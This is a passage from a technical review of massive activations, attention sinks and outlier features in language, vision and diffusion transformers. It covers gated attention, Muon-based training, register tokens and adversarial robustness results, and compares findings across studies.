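The matrix $W_\theta$ is learned, and each gate value lies between 0 and 1. When a head isn't needed, a gate value near zero can make its output close to zero, whereas a standard head can produce such a small output only by attending to a token with a very small value vector.

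Qiu, Wang and colleagues compared gates in mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters. The activation column shows the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers.

| Gate | Average gate value | Largest activation | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| On head output, separate for each coordinate | 0.116 | 94 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
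| On head output, one value per head | 0.172 | 98 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| On head output, shared by all heads | 0.271 | 286 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| On value vectors | 0.221 | 125 | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| On head output, same for every input | 0.335 | 471 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| On head output, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The gate on the value vectors gives the clearest evidence that massive activations limit what the first token adds to a head's output. It reduces massive activations almost as much as the best gates do, but the first token still receives 30% of the attention. This gate depends on the token that receives attention, so it can shrink the first token's value vector directly. The model then no longer needs massive activations to limit that token's effect, but its heads still need somewhere to put surplus attention. V-scale, which also shrinks small value vectors,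 had the same outcome.

A gate on the head output also removes the need for a sink, if the gate can get close to zero and depends on the current token. A gate that never falls below 0.5 changes little. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same dependence on the current token in their 7-billion-parameter models. Gates computed only from a token's position or its original embedding left sink ratios of 41.1% and 31.1%, with largest activations of 1,755 and 1,966. They conclude that a sink acts as a kind of gate that reduces a head's output depending on the context.

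Gating also improved the models. The best gate lowered perplexity more than adding four experts with 400 million parameters did, and it increased running time by less than 2%. A 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters could be trained at a learning rate of 0.008 with the gate, but diverged without it. Qiu, Wang and colleagues suggest that smaller activations reduce rounding errors during training. Around 2,622, the usual 16-bit training format, bfloat16, can represent only multiples of 16, so adding less than 8 to such a value may have no effect.

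Gated models also performed better than ungated ones on texts longer than those they had been trained on. After Qiu, Wang and colleagues extended the context limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark at the full length and the ungated one scored 31.7. The two had scored nearly the same at 32,000 tokens before the extension. The main drawback of gating is that it uses more memory, because the extra linear layer produces more activations to store during training, as *What Makes Position Zero Special?* points out.

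*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports a small pilot in which a gate did not clearly weaken the sink. The pilot is a poor test of gating in large models because its largest activations averaged only 74.9 even without a gate, which is below the threshold for massive activations.

### Released models with gates or learned sinks

Alibaba's Qwen team developed gated attention and uses it in Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5. Qiu, Huang and colleagues report that the largest activation in Qwen3-Next's residual stream is 38.5. In Qwen3-235B, which does not use gated attention, two coordinates of the first token exceed 1,000.

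OpenAI's gpt-oss models use learned sink scores instead. Other studies found massive activations on the models' BOS token, but Qiu, Huang and colleagues found none. They describe the hidden states of "real tokens", so they may have left out the BOS token. If so, the learned sink keeps massive activations off ordinary tokens but doesn't prevent them altogether.

Removing massive activations does not remove every large value. Qwen3-Next, Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss all have coordinates that are large on nearly all tokens, much like outlier features. Qiu, Huang and colleagues call these residual sinks. The main one in Qwen3-Next is coordinate 1572. In the team's 2-billion-parameter models, gating the attention heads lowered the largest activation from 6,000 to 2,800, and the large activations that remained were mostly residual sinks.

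Qiu, Huang and colleagues argue that residual sinks control the size of a vector's other values through normalisation. The learned scales for the sink coordinates are tiny (0.006 in one case, against an average of about 1), so the large values contribute little after normalisation. When they added a second gate after each RMSNorm to do this rescaling directly, the largest activation fell to 430 and the loss improved slightly, from 1.957 to 1.951.

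### Changing the optimiser and the loss

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, left attention as it was and changed the parts of training that favour individual coordinates. They replaced Adam with Muon, an optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole. Muon decomposes the matrix of averaged gradients $G$ into directions and sizes, then sets all the sizes to one:

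$$G = U\Sigma V^{\top} \;\longrightarrow\; UV^{\top} .$$

Rotating the coordinates rotates this update in the same way, so Muon treats all coordinates alike. The second change was an RMSNorm with a single learned scale for the whole vector. Park and colleagues kept Adam for the embeddings, where Muon would have slowed training by a further 6%. Using Adam there could bring the outliers back, so their third change was to add a learned matrix after the embedding layer and another before the output layer. These matrices spread large values over many coordinates and can be merged into neighbouring weights after training.

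The models compared had 1.4 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, was 1,818.56 for the model trained with Adam and 0.04 for the model with all three changes. It was between 67 and 1,575 for the other models trained with Muon, so changing the optimiser alone was not enough to bring it close to zero. The table shows average scores on ten benchmarks.

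| Training | 16-bit score | 4-bit score | 4-bit perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 41.5 | 26.8 | About 80,000 |
| All three changes | 41.4 | 37.5 | 19.6 |

The changes do not reduce performance at full precision, and they make the model usable at 4 bits, unlike the model trained with Adam. They increase training time by only about 2%. Park and colleagues then trained a model with all three changes on a trillion tokens. It still had no outliers and scored 35.7 at 4 bits.

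Attention sinks remained in these models. Low kurtosis doesn't rule out a long vector for the first token, so the models could still be using one to form sinks. This is worth checking because the first token in models trained with OrthoAdam kept very large activations unless the softmax was also changed. Spreading the size over many coordinates still solves most of the problem for low-precision arithmetic.

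A penalty in the training loss can also prevent large activations. *TWEO* (2026) adds one that reduces the largest values from over 10,000 to under 20, which allows training entirely in 8-bit floating point. The paper attributes the large values to weight vectors that point in nearly the same direction. This matches LLaMA-2-7B, where the neurons that write massive activations have parallel gate and up rows.

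### A protected channel for the answer

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* tests another possible cause. The residual stream serves both as working memory, which later blocks may overwrite, and as the source of the final prediction. Massive activations might keep something stable as the stream changes. If so, they should disappear from a model that stores its answer outside that stream.

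The paper therefore splits the stream in two. Blocks can write to and erase from a scratch stream $D$, but they can only add to a second stream $C$:

$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\, P(D_\ell),$$

where $P$ is a learned map and the gate $c_\ell$ controls how much each block adds. By the end of training, the model makes its predictions from $C$ alone. The table shows the results for models with 290 million parameters. The ratio compares the coordinate with the largest average size to the median coordinate, so it is not comparable with the ratios in the 2024 definition. Concentration is the size of the dominant coordinate on the first token divided by its average size over all tokens.

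| Stream | Ratio | Concentration on first token |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard model with normalised queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Scratch stream $D$ | 17.8 | 2.63 |
| Answer stream $C$ | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Answer stream $C$, stronger penalty on additions | 6.3 | 4.69 |

The paper concludes that the model rebuilds massive activations in the stream from which it predicts, and that they therefore have a function. But the large values in $C$ may have been copied from $D$. $C$ consists of mapped copies of $D$, the map starts training as the identity, and the dominant coordinate is the same in both.

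The standard model is also an odd baseline because its concentration of 1.01 means that its dominant coordinate is about as large on other tokens as on the first. That fits an outlier feature better than a massive activation. The experiment used one random seed per model, and the 290-million-parameter models predicted text worse than the 160-million-parameter ones (perplexity of about 56 versus 41).

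The scratch stream provides better evidence, because it still has a dominant coordinate that is largest on the first token even though it no longer has to hold the answer. This counts against the idea that massive activations result from the residual stream's double role. The result doesn't show that they are hard to prevent through architectural changes in general, because the blocks in this model still use ordinary softmax attention and still read a normalised vector dominated by the scratch stream.

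## Vision transformers: fixed coordinates without a fixed token

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 14 by 14 pixels gives 256 tokens. Many models also add a class token, a learned vector that starts the same for every image and ends up representing the image as a whole. The model uses no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other.

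So no patch is special in the way a language model's first token is. If massive activations depended on such a token, vision transformers would have none. But if a model only needs some token to hold a constant, vision transformers should have them too, though not always on the same patch.

### CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE

Sun, Chen and colleagues examined the 24-layer versions (ViT-L) of three models. OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with captions, Meta trained DINOv2 on images without labels, and MAE learned by filling in hidden parts of images. CLIP and DINOv2 have fewer than four massive activations per image, which occur at fixed coordinates but on different patches from image to image. MAE has no massive activations, but its coordinate 927 is large on all tokens, so that coordinate is more like an outlier feature.

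The causal mask is therefore not necessary for massive activations, though it probably explains why language models put them on the first token.

Massive activations also appear much later in vision transformers than in most language models. They first appear at layer 13 in CLIP, compared with layer 2 of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B. In DINOv2 they also appear late and are gone from the final layer's output. The first token in a language model can be identified after a single attention block, but a vision model may have to compare patches over several layers to distinguish those that can safely be overwritten.

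The values are also smaller. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) puts them below about 500. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) reports an average vector length in DINOv2 ViT-L of 523 for the affected patches and 54 for ordinary background patches. Some of these values may miss the second threshold of the 2024 definition, which is 1,000 times the median. Even if one coordinate held all of that 523, the median would have to be about 0.5 or less, and an ordinary patch has a root mean square of 1.7.

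CLIP nevertheless depends on its massive activations. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the two largest to zero after layer 13, accuracy on ImageNet, an image classification test with 1,000 categories, dropped significantly. Setting them to their means instead made almost no difference.

Jiang and colleagues ran a more informative version of this test on OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, an open counterpart of CLIP. When they silenced the few neurons that produce the large values, accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then added one fixed key and value to every attention head without retraining the model, using the same kind of parameter that kept massive activations from forming in GPT-2. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, although no token had an unusually long vector in any layer.

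This supports the bias interpretation more strongly than replacing the values with their means does, because that replacement barely changes the normalised vector in LLaMA-2-7B. Here the large values are absent, and a constant serves the same function. Removing the values also does less damage than in LLaMA-2-7B, since the remaining 55.6% accuracy is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

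### Which patches, and what triggers them

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) had already identified the affected patches by the length of their vectors. In the largest DINOv2 model, 2.37% of tokens had vectors longer than 150, while most patches were below 100. The long vectors occurred on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, often in plain background. This fits the explanation for full stops and words such as "of" in language models, because overwriting a patch removes little information when the patches around it show the same thing.

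In DINOv2, long vectors appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes, and only after a third of training. But Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, also found them in small versions of OpenCLIP and of DeiT3, a model trained on labelled images.

The values are written in a similar way to those in LLaMA-2-7B. In OpenCLIP, Jiang and colleagues traced them to a single feed-forward block near the middle of the network, where fewer than ten neurons are consistently very active on the affected patches. Neurons of this kind in the layer before have unusually large outgoing weights at the same few coordinates, including 408 and 579. The researchers could move the long vectors anywhere in the image, even into the shape of a heart, by copying the neurons' highest activation to chosen patches and setting their activations to zero elsewhere.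 Doing the same with random neurons had little effect.

Moving the large values onto a patch also shows that they nearly erase its other contents, as massive activations do in language models. CLIP can misclassify an object that has the name of a different object written on it. This happened with 50.5% of about 1,000 test images, but with only 7.5% after the researchers moved the large values onto the writing.

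The neurons' trigger must differ from the one in LLaMA-2-7B, which is a token that attends only to itself. Ma and colleagues propose that the trigger in vision models is attention to the class token. In DINOv2 ViT-L, patches that later developed long vectors directed up to 40% of their attention to the class token, and this share peaked two or three layers before their vectors grew. When the researchers blocked all attention from patches to the class token, the average length of these vectors fell by 76%, from 523 to 124, while the vectors of ordinary background patches shrank only from 54 to 49.

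That is good evidence that the class token contributes, but some of the large values may have moved to other patches. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that when the tokens with extreme values are masked, a few other tokens take over their role. Ma and colleagues could have missed such a move because they chose the patches in the unmodified model and followed the same ones after the change. The background average would barely have shown it either, since it would have risen by only about 2 if one background patch in 200 had grown to a length of 500.

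### Register tokens

The long vectors cause problems for tasks that use individual patches, such as outlining objects. Darcet and colleagues therefore added registers, extra learned tokens that are present in every input and discarded at the output. In models trained with registers, the long vectors disappeared from the patches. One register was enough to clean up the attention maps, though the researchers used four in most experiments. In a test of locating objects without labels, DINOv2's success rate rose from 35.3% to 55.4%, while its ImageNet accuracy rose only from 84.3% to 84.8%.

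Adding registers moves the massive activations but does not remove them. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only on register 3, which also receives most of the class token's attention in the last layer. When this vision model has tokens with no other function, its massive activations occur at a fixed token, much as they do in language models.

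### Constant or memory

Darcet and colleagues saw the long vectors as a kind of memory where the model stores and processes information about the whole image. To test this, they trained linear classifiers on single tokens. A classifier identified aircraft types correctly 79.1% of the time from a long-vector patch and 17.1% from an ordinary one. Long-vector patches were worse than ordinary ones for predicting their own position (22.8% against 41.7%) and for reconstructing their own pixels.

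Sun, Chen and colleagues argued instead that registers are biases. After every layer, they replaced each register with its average over 10,000 images, so that it could carry no information about the image being classified. The largest model's ImageNet accuracy stayed at 87.0%, and the accuracy of the three smaller ones changed by at most 0.2 percentage points.

The two results are compatible, because a linear classifier can find information in a token even if the model never uses it. If patches develop long vectors after attending to the class token, they could hold a copy of what the class token already contains. Baxevanakis and colleagues provide some support for this. They confirmed that long-vector patches are better than ordinary ones for classifying images in DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT3, but adding the registers to a classifier's other inputs, the class token and the patch average, brought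 no clear gain. In PVT, a design that reduces the image's resolution in stages, the long-vector patches were worse than ordinary ones.

A third possibility is that different registers serve different purposes. Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026), in *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, studied models that generate images by removing noise step by step. Classifiers trained on the registers with the longest vectors were right about 2% of the time, while those trained on some of the other registers reached about 90%. So the large values and the image information were mostly on separate tokens. *VGGT-Ω* (2026) uses registers by design to pass information between images.

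One recent result seems to contradict the bias reading. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) replaced registers with a mean in the smallest DINOv2 with registers. Replacing one of the four hardly changed the model's output vectors, but replacing two reduced their cosine similarity to the originals by about 0.5. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced all four in the same size of model, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. The choice of mean could explain the difference, because averaging over images preserves a massive activation, whereas averaging over the four registers would shrink it.

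Varma and colleagues also report that disrupting the "outlier" patches of the smallest ordinary DINOv2 has almost no effect. This result provides little evidence about massive activations, because they selected the longest 2.37% of vectors, a group that exists in any model, and other studies found no true outliers in this one.

For image classification, the evidence favours the bias interpretation. The evidence is less clear for tasks such as segmentation and depth estimation, because the experiments with fixed registers and fixed keys measured only classification.

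### Attacks on small vision models and other networks

Fahradyan and colleagues, who linked massive activations to robustness in Pythia, looked for the same link in small vision transformers, a small GPT trained on Shakespeare and simpler networks. They used AutoAttack, a set of methods that search for a tiny change that alters a model's prediction. These methods change the pixels for vision models and the token embeddings for language models.

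The table shows the effect of zeroing either the four largest activations or four random ones. The last column gives the number of neurons that switch on or off within a small neighbourhood of the input.

| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Predictions that survived the attack | Neurons that switch nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | None | 71.9% | 39.8% | 48 |
| ViT Tiny | Four largest | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62 |
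| ViT Tiny | Four random | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47 |
| Small GPT | None | 63.5% | 59.4% | 12 |
| Small GPT | Four largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43 |
| Small GPT | Four random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 12 |

Removing the large values makes both models easier to attack. As in Pythia, they attribute this to the distance from the points where neurons switch. In transformers, normalisation offers a simpler explanation. The large value causes normalisation to shrink the token's other entries, along with any small change an attack has made to them. Zeroing the large value restores that change to full size. This explanation is incomplete, because robustness and large values also rise together in their ResNet18, which has no normalisation layers.

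In their vision transformers, the large values are on the class token, rather than on patches as they are in CLIP and DINOv2. They suggest this is enough for robustness because the model classifies the image from that token alone. However, their plot compares the class token with only six patches, so other patches could also have large values.

They tested the role of residual connections only in a simple eight-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. Without these connections, large values still appeared in the first layer but faded over the following ones, as expected, since each layer then replaces the previous vector instead of adding to it. In a similar network with residual connections, the coordinates of the large values were the same for all images of one digit but differed between digits. These values therefore carry information about the input, unlike the nearly constant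 values in LLaMA-2-7B, and probably have a different function.

### Diffusion transformers

*Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that diffusion transformers have large values at fixed coordinates on every patch, such as coordinate 810 in Stable Diffusion 3. These coordinates are closer to outlier features than to massive activations. Disrupting them removes fine detail from the generated image but mostly preserves its objects and layout.

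Starodubcev and colleagues found no patches with unusually long vectors in most of these models, but when they added registers, the registers developed such vectors. They attribute this to every patch counting towards the training loss, which leaves none available to hold a constant. The same reasoning could explain why MAE, which learns by reconstructing patches, has no massive activations, but the larger DINOv2 models develop them even though their training also includes predicting the content of hidden patches.
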